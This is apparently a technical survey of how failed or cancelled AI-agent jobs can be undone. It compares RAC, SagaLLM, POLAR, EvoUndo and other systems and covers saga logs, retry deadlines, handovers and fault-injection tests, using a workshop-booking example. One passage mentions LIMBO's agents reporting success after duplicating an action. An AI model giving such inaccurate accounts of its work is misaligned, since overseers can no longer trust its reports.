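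The comparison itself is loose. A summary table rates SagaLLM as "Full", "Always" or "Guaranteed" on various abilities but gives no success rates. The paper also says that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, although GPT-o1 produced a schedule that got everyone to the wedding on time. Pat had driven for 10 minutes of a 40-minute journey when travel times tripled. SagaLLM's formula multiplies only the remaining time:

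10 + 3 × (40 − 10) = 100 minutes.

GPT-o1's schedule has Pat leaving at 12:50 and arriving at 14:30, the same 100 minutes. The researchers object that GPT-o1 should first have checked whether Pat had already passed the accident.

### RAC, algorithm by algorithm

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* leaves the planning to an ordinary agent and puts most of the recovery in code around the agent's tool calls. It describes this recovery in three algorithms. The test agents follow the ReAct pattern, in which a model chooses one action, looks at the result and chooses the next.

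Algorithm 1 intercepts every tool call. It adds a "pending" record to a persistent log, runs the tool, and then either stores the result and marks the record "completed" or marks it "failed" and starts recovery. It can also use user-written prompts to check for errors in results that the tool reported as successful.

When a call fails, Algorithm 2 uses error codes and a model to determine whether the problem looks temporary. If it does, the software repeats the call, pausing between attempts. If that doesn't work, a model looks for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, the software rolls everything back.

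Algorithm 3 performs the rollback by rebuilding the graph of what happened from the log and sorting it so that each step comes before the steps it depends on. For each step, it finds a compensating action, takes the inputs from the recorded call and its result, and runs the action. For the workshop, it would cancel the hotel and then the flight. In the published pseudocode, one failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report, even if other steps have not yet been compensated.

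The software then adds a summary to the agent's context. Suppose one agent changes a traveller's flight, the hotel change fails, and a later agent is supposed to charge a fee for both. RAC reverses the flight change and records the reversal. The later agent can then decide not to charge the fee, without sorting out the failure itself. This seems a sensible use of a model, since the decision depends on what the fee was for.

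The design handles the €500 deposit badly. A timeout looks temporary, so RAC would probably repeat the request. None of the three algorithms uses an idempotency key or checks with the venue first, so the repeat could pay a second deposit. If the repeats also timed out, the model might find a different hall and pay for that one too. A later rollback uses the list of completed actions, so it would skip the original deposit, which the log lists as failed.

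RAC also undoes the whole job or nothing. If the subagent couldn't order a welcome gift, and retrying the call and finding an alternative both failed, RAC would cancel the flight and the hotel. Its developers leave partial rollback to future work.

An orchestrator crash can also prevent recovery, because recovery starts when the interceptor catches an error, and the interceptor usually runs inside the agent's program. The developers suggest that for some frameworks the recovery software could run as a separate service, with the log in an external database. A coordinator could then run Algorithm 3 after a crash, but the published tests don't include this.

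### Who knows the inverse?

RAC can get a tool's inverse from the developer's settings, the tool's own description or a model, and it tries the model last. The paper is inconsistent about whether the settings or the description comes first, which would matter if they listed different inverses.

The tool's description uses an addition to the Model Context Protocol, an annotation called `x-compensation-tool`. For `book_flight`, its value is `cancel_flight`. The named tool must be on the same server. If nobody has specified how to fill in that tool's inputs, a model compares them with the earlier results and should work out that the cancellation needs the booking reference.

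This leaves the choice to the people who know the tool best, and they only have to make it once. But the annotation holds only a single name, so it can't record the flight's €60 fee or the hotel's 18:00 deadline, or describe a cancellation by phone.

An obvious inverse may also be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi tested several on real tools in *Can You Undo It?* (2026). Deleting a database table that an agent had created made the database look as it did before, but also erased a row that somebody else had since added. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of files, failed to restore everything when a merge was pending. A model that relies on the tools' names would probably choose both inverses.

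### Testing RAC's assumption on the invitations

RAC assumes that a tool with no known inverse has no side effects. Its developers defend this with the example of printing text to the screen, which can't be undone. They argue that the software would be unusable if it raised an error every time this happened.

Suppose the subagent sends the fifty invitations one at a time and the mail server fails after the twentieth. If repeating the call and looking for an alternative both fail, RAC cancels the hotel and the flight. It finds no inverse for the twenty emails already sent, so it treats them as harmless. Twenty customers now have invitations to a workshop that nobody from the company can travel to, and the rollback doesn't include notifying them. RAC would also treat a non-refundable deposit as harmless if the venue offered no refund tool.

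The developers are too pessimistic when they argue that no compensation system can do anything about a side effect that has no inverse. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested compensating for a posted letter by sending a second one, and a model could write a decent apology. Even if it couldn't, the software could list the twenty emails in its report.

Waghmare and Sufi assume the opposite. Their classification runs from R0, for calls that only read, to R4, for effects that nobody can undo, and they put any unknown tool in R4. They also put delivering content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, so the invitations would need approval before they went out.

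Their registry of 536 tools gives a rough idea of how often RAC's assumption would be wrong. It puts 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4. If none of these has an inverse, about a quarter of the tools without one have irreversible effects. However, the labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated. Some R4 tools also have a matching delete tool, which a model might mistake for an inverse.

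The cautious default requires some attention. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free runs, their software would have requested approval about 1.6 times per run. A developer can avoid such requests for printing by classifying it as harmless once. RAC could likewise separate tools known to be harmless from those for which it found no inverse, and request approval only for the second group.

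### Inverses that people write and code searches

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a human curator to record which tool reverses which, and under what conditions. A model can draft these relations, but the software ignores the drafts until somebody approves them. Before an agent makes a change, the software looks for a sequence of actions that would undo it.

Each action in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1, and the sequence gets the lowest score of any action in it. If the curator is certain how to compensate for a step, its score is

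1 − loss,

where the loss is a weight that the curator chose for that kind of cost. With a loss of 0.14 for the flight's fee, the flight scores 0.86. The hotel scores 1 while cancellation is free and 0 after 18:00, and the invitations score 0. The software refuses anything below 0.80, so it would allow the two bookings and block the invitations. If the curator had set the flight's loss at 0.25, it would also block the flight.

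The tests used τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer service benchmark used to test Atomix. POLAR raised the average reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of business, with the largest gains for weaker models handling airline bookings. A simplified version of SagaLLM's approach, a register of compensating actions, raised the average reward in 7 combinations and lowered it in 11. The reward measures whether the agent did what the customer wanted, so these figures don't show how much harm either method prevented. But they suggest that adding compensation to a capable agent can make it worse at its ordinary work.

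### RAC against SagaLLM

RAC's developers compared it with SagaLLM and plain agents, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these tests, RAC normally prompted the model to identify both the inverses and their inputs.

On τ²-bench, an agent succeeded if it either completed the task or declined it without leaving side effects. RAC and SagaLLM both scored between 97% and 100% in all three types of business, while plain agents scored between 45% and 90%. Because declining a task could count as success, SagaLLM scored 100% in telecom while completing only 2% of the tasks. It declined the rest, which left it very little to compensate. RAC succeeded in 99% of the telecom tasks and completed 99%.

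The five original problems from REALM-Bench were too easy to separate the systems by success rate, since plain agents solved all of them in every run. But token use and running time differed a lot. On one wedding problem, SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took almost 11 minutes, while RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds.

The more useful results come from three problems the developers added, in which the prompt doesn't warn the agent about the failure. They ran each problem three times, then did the same with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The table gives the number of successes out of three.

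| Problem | Model | Plain agent | Plain agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail temporarily | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third passenger's booking fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
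| Third passenger's booking fails | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group-booking problem resembles the workshop most closely. The agent books flights for three people one at a time, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. This is the only one of the three problems designed to require undoing several completed actions, and every system failed it when using the stronger model.

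The developers suspect that hallucinations caused the worse results with GPT-5.4. That is plausible for RAC, whose fixed code can order the cancellations correctly but can't correct a wrong tool or booking reference. They also tested a version of RAC with inverses specified by a person, but they report no results from it for the group booking, so it is unclear whether the model's choice of inverse was at fault.

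Even when RAC solved this problem, it may have made unnecessary compensations. The table of results lists 15 for the group booking, where two would have been enough. This is apparently an average per run, since other entries in the column are fractions. At the workshop's fee of €60, cancelling 15 flights would cost €900 instead of €120. When the developers removed SagaLLM's limits for the permanent machine failure, it replanned ten times, made 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before giving up.

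With only three runs, the difference between RAC and SagaLLM on the group booking could easily be chance. Two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and one out of three with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

The SagaLLM results also come from a repaired version of its code. RAC's developers couldn't get the published code to run and received no reply from its authors. They added a missing part, changed the prompts and fixed errors in the model-generated code. They released the modified version so others can check it, but SagaLLM's authors might have repaired it differently.

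Some of the paper's claims don't match its tables. According to the text, RAC was faster than SagaLLM on the telecom tasks and used fewer tokens, but in the table RAC took 58 seconds to SagaLLM's 32 and used 176,000 tokens to SagaLLM's 100,000. RAC also used about twice as many tokens as SagaLLM on the group booking, despite a general claim that it is at least 1.5 times as economical on complex problems. On one of the Thanksgiving problems, RAC has three successes in one table and one in another. The paper also calls the stronger model GPT-5.4 in one place and GPT-5 in another.

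RAC's design is therefore better supported than its measured reliability. Recovery code that reads a log doesn't need to replan the job, which probably explains most of the savings on the easier problems. It is still unclear whether a model can be trusted to supply the inverses.

### Undo in cloud operations

Undo is easier when the company controls the system that the agent changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud services. Separate agents detect, diagnose and try to fix a problem, and an undo agent can reverse the attempted fix.

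Kang and colleagues say the system treats each attempted repair as a limited transaction with a saved starting point. The undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and the system reverses them if a measure of the service's health has worsened. For example, if a repair clears one alert but sets off three others, the system returns to the starting point and can try something else.

This makes it much easier to notice that compensation is needed, because the decision rests on a measurement. The workshop has no such measurement, since a confirmed flight looks the same whether or not the event will take place. The company also can't restore an airline to an earlier state the way an operator can restore its own settings.

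*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that STRATUS fixed problems at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks for cloud operations. The figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from being able to undo a failed repair.

*GoEX* (2024), an earlier system, relied on people to notice when an action needed undoing. It argued that checking an action after seeing its result is often much easier than judging it beforehand. Its runtime therefore let a person reverse what a model had done, or limited the possible damage in advance. This works only while someone is watching and the runtime is still running. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) points out that GoEX and several later systems keep the recovery record inside the runtime that wrote it. A crash can therefore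 destroy the undo commands.

### A test of inverses that models wrote

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of compensations written by a model. The agents changed their own software, for example by editing settings, adding tools or opening network connections. For each of 600 tasks, a model wrote the change, a program to save whatever the change might overwrite, and a program to restore it.

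The software has to save a setting's old value before the model changes it, because the new value doesn't show what the old one was. If the model raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, for example, the recovery program needs the saved 30 to restore it. If there was no limit before, the program has to delete the setting instead. The same model output must work in both cases, so the researchers ran it from many different starting points. To pass, a recovery program had to work in at least 19 of 20 hidden cases in each of two groups.

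Of the 600 changes, 478 worked as intended, but the recovery program failed the test for 197 of those. A model that can carry out an action may therefore fail to write its inverse about 41% of the time, at least on a first attempt.

The researchers then gave a model up to four attempts to repair each failed program, under four sets of conditions.

| Feedback on the failure | Basic set of recovery commands | Fuller set of commands |
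|---|---|---|
| general | 0 of 197 repaired | 180 of 197 |
| detailed | 38 of 197 | 167 of 197 |

The basic set had no commands for restoring files, closing network connections or putting software components back in their original order, so many failures were impossible to repair with it. Detailed feedback helped with the basic set but made results slightly worse with the fuller one, though not for a second model. A model therefore needs suitable undo commands before better prompting can help much. For the workshop, the equivalent is a booking service that offers a cancellation tool.

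Saving and restoring the affected state worked better than the models' programs. When something else in the software had changed in the meantime, this simpler method recovered all 300 tasks in one test, against 243 for EvoUndo. When the same part had changed, it recovered 159, against 131. It recovered every task that EvoUndo did. A program that writes its own inverses is therefore worth using mainly where direct restoration isn't possible, as with a hotel booking, but the experiment didn't include outside services. A company also can't test a cancellation on 40 copies of a hotel's booking system before using it on the real one.

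### A fresh model with only the saga log

None of these experiments gave a new model a dead orchestrator's log and asked it to finish or undo the job. The closest evidence is discouraging, but it comes from software with few means of recovery. In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues tested a version of EvoUndo that kept a local journal of its calls but couldn't query the services and had no registered inverses. It recovered in 44% of cases, compared with 43% for repeating the call.

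A fresh model would have a much better chance with the full log of workshop-31 and access to the providers. It could match QX7F2M to the airline's cancellation tool and see that the hotel depends on the flight. However, code could do both more reliably by copying the reference from the receipt and reading the dependencies in order. With a poorer log, a model has to work out more from less evidence.

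A model is probably most useful before the crash. While the subagent is booking the hotel, it can see the cancellation terms and propose a compensating action for the log. Code can then check that the named tool exists and accepts the proposed inputs, and a person can approve any kind of cancellation the company hasn't used before. After the crash, code should detect the unfinished saga, fill in the inputs and run the approved actions in order. The agent that did the work is a poor judge of whether the work needs undoing, given how often LIMBO's agents reported success after duplicating an action.

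A model can still help at 14:10. It could read an email from the venue and suggest which payment it refers to, or draft a correction for customers who have received an invitation. It could also notice that the invitations name the wrong city, which no tool would report as an error. If the log has no inverse for a step, the model can search the provider's terms and propose one, but the coordinator should treat the proposal as a draft. The hotel booking is free to cancel until 18:00, so somebody has almost four hours to check it.

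## What can go wrong while the work is being undone?

Suppose the events manager replies at 17:40 that the company no longer wants the workshop. The recovery coordinator has both booking references, permission to cancel, and 20 minutes before the hotel's deadline. Even so, a cancellation may not go through, or someone may already have done something that depends on the work it is about to undo.

### When a cancellation fails

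If the hotel won't accept a cancellation, the job reaches neither of the two endings that Garcia-Molina and Salem guarantee, however good the log is.

| Why the cancellation fails | Workshop example | Does repeating it help? | What the coordinator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| the provider is down | the hotel's booking service returns errors | yes, for a while | retry, and alert a person while a phone call could still work |
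| the window has closed | it is after 18:00 | no | stop, and ask a person |
| the inputs are wrong | the hotel receives the flight's reference | no | copy the right reference from the receipt, or ask a person |
| the coordinator crashes | the airline cancels the flight, but nobody logs its reply | yes | a successor sends the same cancellation again |

*Integrity Problems in Distributed Accounting Systems with Semantic ACID Properties* (Frank, 2000) describes a model that treats every compensation as retriable. If the pivot fails, software stores each compensation request permanently and resubmits it until the receiving database commits it. This works for returning goods to stock, because the company's own warehouse database will still accept the entry tomorrow. It may not work for the hotel booking, because free cancellation ends at 18:00.

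The last row of the table shows why compensations must be idempotent, as Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* also advises. Sending "cancel QX7F2M" twice is harmless if the successor counts "already cancelled" as a success. The reply "no such booking" is more ambiguous, because the airline may have deleted the cancelled booking or the successor may have the wrong reference. In the second case, the saga would close with the flight still booked.

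MicroProfile (2023), a specification for long-running jobs shared by several Java services, partly avoids this ambiguity. A service that has finished compensating may answer further requests with a "gone" code, which means it no longer has any part in the job.

Some compensations cannot themselves be undone. If twenty invitations had gone out, the coordinator would send twenty corrections. If it crashed after the twelfth, its successor would have to work out who had already received a correction. If the coordinator kept a log entry for each recipient, the successor might resend only the correction that was in progress during the crash.

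### When to stop retrying

Temporal's advice to let compensations retry until they succeed suits actions that don't become more expensive to undo over time. Suppose the hotel keeps the full €300 for cancellations after 18:00, and its booking service is down from 17:44 until 18:03. A coordinator that retries every minute will get through at 18:03 and cancel the room for no refund. The company then loses both the money and the booking, which it might have moved to another date or given to a colleague.

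The limit on retries should therefore depend on the deadline. If a person needs ten minutes to phone the hotel, the coordinator should raise the alarm by 17:50 and keep trying in the meantime. arc42 recommends paging an operator when a compensation fails permanently and setting an alert based on the age of the oldest unfinished saga. A one-hour age limit would have flagged workshop-31 in mid-afternoon, but neither alert accounts for the hotel's terms.

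Before each retry, the coordinator should check whether the last attempt worked. Helidon's *Long Running Actions (LRA)*, the documentation of a Java framework, describes a coordinator that repeats a call that failed or is still in progress, but first checks the service's status if one is available. For a booking with an outside hotel, the coordinator can check by looking up the booking.

A stuck cancellation shouldn't hold up the others either. The coordinator can cancel the flight while the hotel's service is down, even though reverse order puts the hotel first. Microsoft notes that compensations needn't run in exactly the reverse order, that some can run in parallel, and that those for the data most sensitive to inconsistency can run first. For bookings, it makes sense to start with the one that has the earliest deadline.

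### The handover at 18:05

If the hotel still hasn't confirmed a cancellation by 18:05, the job needs to end in a state that people can recognise as incomplete. In MicroProfile, a job ends as "Cancelled" if every participant has compensated and as "FailedToCancel" if at least one couldn't. A participant that can never compensate must keep a record of that until it receives an instruction to delete it, because its first report may get lost. An administrator may then have to fix the problem by hand.

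In these terms, the airline has compensated, the hotel has failed to compensate, and the workshop as a whole is "FailedToCancel". The specification has no state for the deposit, which the venue may never have taken.

The person who takes over needs more than a label. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* routes difficult decisions to people but leaves open how to present them. For the workshop, the handover could look like this:

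| What the person needs to know | Entry at 18:05 |
|---|---|
| Ending | partly compensated; automatic retries have stopped |
| Reason for undoing | the events manager called off the workshop at 17:40 |
| Undone | flight QX7F2M, cancelled at 17:46 for a €60 fee; €360 due back |
| Failed | the hotel; errors from 17:44, and no reply to the last request at 17:58 |
| Unknown | the €500 deposit, requested at 14:01 under workshop-31-T3; the venue hasn't answered |
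| Never started | the invitations, so there are no customers to tell |
| Possible loss | from €60 to €860 |
| Next steps | ask the hotel whether the 17:58 request arrived, and if not, whether it will waive the charge or move the booking; ask the venue whether a payment is queued |
| Avoid | cancelling the room again before speaking to the hotel; paying the deposit again |
| Permission | the coordinator's right to cancel the room ended at 18:00; the events manager can grant a new one |

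The €860 is the flight's fee plus €300 for the room and €500 for the deposit. The times of the failed requests are worth including because the company can use them to show the hotel that it tried to cancel before the deadline. The person should take over the claim on the saga before phoning anyone, so that a restarted coordinator doesn't cancel the room while the hotel is agreeing to move it.

### When somebody has built on the unfinished work

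A compensation can also do damage even when it succeeds. Suppose the company's website stores each customer's name in a single field. A registration agent is adding a separate field for first names when its orchestrator crashes. A reminder agent is working on the same site for a different job.

| Time | What happens | Version running |
|---|---|---|
| 13:40 | the registration agent adds a first-name field to the customer database | 1 |
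| 13:50 | it deploys version 2, which asks new customers for a first name | 2 |
| 14:02 | its orchestrator crashes before it has filled in the field for existing customers | 2 |
| 14:05 | the reminder agent deploys version 3, which is version 2 plus emails that greet customers by first name | 3 |
| 14:10 | a recovery coordinator restores version 1 | 1 |
| 14:11 | the coordinator deletes the first-name field | 1 |

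Both compensations work, and the coordinator records the registration job as fully undone. But the reminders have stopped without any error, and the reminder agent's log still lists them as live. The first names that customers entered after 13:50 are gone. If somebody deploys version 3 again at 14:30, it will look for a field that no longer exists.

Two well-known database problems occurred here. In a dirty read, one transaction uses data that another later withdraws, as the reminder agent did when it built on version 2. In a lost update, one transaction overwrites another's change without having read it. The coordinator did this when it replaced version 3 with its saved version from before 13:50.

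An ordinary database would abort the second transaction too, in what Korth and colleagues describe as a cascading abort. The reminder agent's deployment can't be aborted because it has already taken effect. It would need its own compensation, and nobody can recall the reminders it has sent. Finishing the registration job by filling in the missing first names would probably do less harm. The coordinator should therefore find out who has used the work before it chooses between undoing and finishing.

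### Marking, reordering and rereading

Frank and Zahle published a set of countermeasures in 1998 for systems that can't hide unfinished work. Frank describes several of them in his 2000 paper and adds two. One is the semantic lock, which marks a record as provisional until the job's pivot has committed. In his example, a salesman's order reduces the stock as he enters each line, but the system keeps these reductions separate from final sales. Once the order is final, retriable steps remove the marks.

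If the registration agent had marked version 2 as provisional, the reminder agent could have waited or built on version 1 instead. This works only if every agent checks for marks. A mark can also be orphaned if the program that should remove it crashes. The saga log should list the marks so that the recovery coordinator can clear them.

The 1998 set includes operations whose order makes no difference, such as deposits and withdrawals. For changes that replace a value, such as a new address, a version file keeps every change with its time, and the latest one sets the current value.

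Den Danske Bank, then Denmark's largest, used this method to run two computer centres that could each take over from the other. Each centre accepted transactions and passed them to the other. This added 8% to processing time. But operations that work in any order can still break a limit. If an account held 1,000 kroner and a customer withdrew 800 at both centres at once, both could accept the withdrawal and leave the account 600 overdrawn. The bank accepted this risk because updates normally arrived quickly and large withdrawals needed a day's notice.

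On the website, the coordinator could switch off the first-name question instead of restoring all of version 1. That would keep the reminder emails running, but the coordinator would still have to leave the database field alone because the emails depend on it.

The coordinator can also reread a record before changing it, to check that the data is still the same. *Page 128* (juliachencoding, 2022) describes this check, quoting a programming book. Frank's *Transaction Design for Databases with High Performance and Availability* recommends it for online orders, where a program reads the customer's record early and needs it again to confirm the sale. At 14:10 the coordinator would expect version 2, find version 3 and stop. The check and the change should be a single step, or another agent could deploy something between them.

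Another countermeasure from the 1998 set is the pessimistic view, which removes options early and restores them late. For example, a shop removes an item from stock as soon as somebody orders it, but returns it to stock only once a cancellation is certain. Other customers may miss a chance to buy the item, but they can't order one the shop doesn't have.

### When the services belong to other companies

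These methods came from systems where one organisation could change the databases, or at least the programs that used them. MicroProfile is meant for looser arrangements and lets each service decide how to protect unfinished work. The workshop company has much less control over the airline and the hotel than over its own website.

| Countermeasure | On the company's website | With the airline, hotel or venue |
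|---|---|---|
| mark work as provisional | works if every agent checks the mark | only if the provider offers a hold |
| use operations that work in any order | works for independent changes | the company can cancel one booking instead of replacing a whole list, but the provider controls how it records this |
| reread before changing | works if the check and the change are one step | helps, but the provider's records may lag or change before the request arrives |
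| take options away early, give them back late | works | works for whatever the company itself offers to others |

Even if the hotel has no provisional status for bookings, the company can mark the booking as provisional in its own accounts. Otherwise a budgeting agent might see €720 of travel at 14:20 and cancel somebody else's trip to make room in the budget. The company can also wait for the venue to confirm before opening registration, so customers don't make plans around a hall the company may not get. These measures protect the company's own staff, agents and customers, but not the hotel's other guests.

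Waiting for every mark to clear would slow down a company with many agents. The book quoted by juliachencoding also suggests choosing the protection for each request based on its business risk. The company could let an agent change a page's colours on top of provisional work but make it wait before changing how customers pay.

### What the five-plane architecture leaves open

The website example involves only two agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, from June 2026, is meant for companies that run many. Its rollback returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each side effect since then. Its author, Krti Tallam, says that compensating while other agents are running is an open problem, because undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

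The architecture uses optimistic concurrency control, in which transactions proceed without waiting for each other and the system checks for conflicts before making their changes final. Tallam doesn't specify how to detect a conflict between agents. She explains that agents' effects vary widely, and that it isn't always possible to determine in advance whether two of them conflict. On the website, one job changes a database field and the other changes an email template that needs that field. A check that compared only the changed items would report no conflict.

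Detecting the conflict wouldn't be enough to fix it either. A database can restart one of the conflicting transactions, but restarting the reminder agent wouldn't recall the emails it had sent. Atomix, which queues irreversible actions, could have held the reminders until the registration job ended, provided both agents used it and it recorded the field as a shared resource.

The architecture's rule on permission makes this gap more serious. A policy that allows an action under some condition also implicitly allows its compensation if the condition later stops holding. Without this rule, a coordinator might not be allowed to clean up. But at 13:50, permission to restore version 1 covered only the registration agent's work, and by 14:10 the same restoration also removed the reminder agent's work. Before removing anything, the coordinator should at least check again whether anyone else depends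 on it.

Tallam tested a reference implementation with simulated agents and infrastructure. The published measurements cover permission checks, speed and audit records, so they provide no evidence about compensation, with or without other agents running.

### How often is recovery code itself faulty?

Recovery code runs rarely, so its mistakes can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. The best-known evidence is old and comes from systems for storing and processing data rather than from agents. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems of this kind. They examined the reports, logs and code for each one and reproduced 73 of the failures.

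Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected most or all users. In 92% of these, the software detected and reported a non-fatal error, but the code for handling it was wrong. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the mistake was trivial, such as an error handler that was empty, only wrote to a log, or still contained a comment like "TODO".

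Yuan and colleagues started from failures, so the 92% is a share of catastrophic failures, not of error handlers. A high share is unsurprising, because a catastrophe in a system built to survive ordinary errors more or less requires the recovery to go wrong too. The figure is still a good reason to test recovery code more than its size would suggest. In the workshop, an equally trivial mistake would be to catch the hotel's error, log "cancellation failed" and then close the saga as if the cancellation had succeeded.

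Red Hat's bug report *LRA doesn't seem to be able to reach end state FailedToCancel* describes almost exactly this mistake in software for compensating jobs. A developer tested a coordinator with two services by making one fail and then making the other report that it couldn't compensate. The coordinator recorded the job as "Cancelled" instead of "FailedToCancel", so an operator who relied on that state would have had no reason to look for leftover work. The coordinator had put the failed service on one list but checked a different list, which was always empty, when it chose the final state.

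The developer added that the official conformance tests didn't seem to cover this case. The tracker lists the problem as resolved. One bug doesn't show how common such bugs are, but this one was in the code meant to report failed compensations. The high failure rate of model-written recovery programs in EvoUndo is newer evidence, and it does come from agents.

### Injecting failures into the recovery

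arc42 recommends causing a failure at every step of a saga and checking that it ends either completed or compensated within a time limit. It also recommends delivering every message twice and checking that each side effect happens once. For the workshop, a tester would need simulated providers and three kinds of fault:

- the provider refuses the request
- the provider carries out the request, but the reply gets lost
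- the program running the saga crashes before logging the reply

Four steps with three faults each make 12 runs. The tester then has to cause failures during compensation. The coordinator cancels the flight if the hotel booking fails, and cancels the hotel and the flight if the venue refuses the deposit. These three cancellations, with three faults each, add nine runs. Repeating the three hotel cancellation runs with the simulated clock at 18:05 tests what happens after the deadline and brings the total to 24.

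Even a set of tests this small could find many bugs. Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of the failures in their sample needed more than one event to trigger them, but 90% needed no more than three, and 98% could occur on three machines or fewer. When a failure needed several events, their order usually mattered. The bug in Red Hat's tracker needed two failures in a particular order, so a test that stopped after the first would have missed it.

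arc42's two acceptable endings are too strict for the runs at 18:05, when no software can get the €300 back. A tester should also accept a declared partial compensation, provided that the handover matches the simulated providers' records. If the handover lists the room as cancelled and the hotel still has the booking, the run fails.

Some test runs should include a second agent. The tester can let it deploy a new version of the website while the first agent's job is half finished, then trigger the rollback. The run fails if the second agent's work disappears and nobody receives a report.
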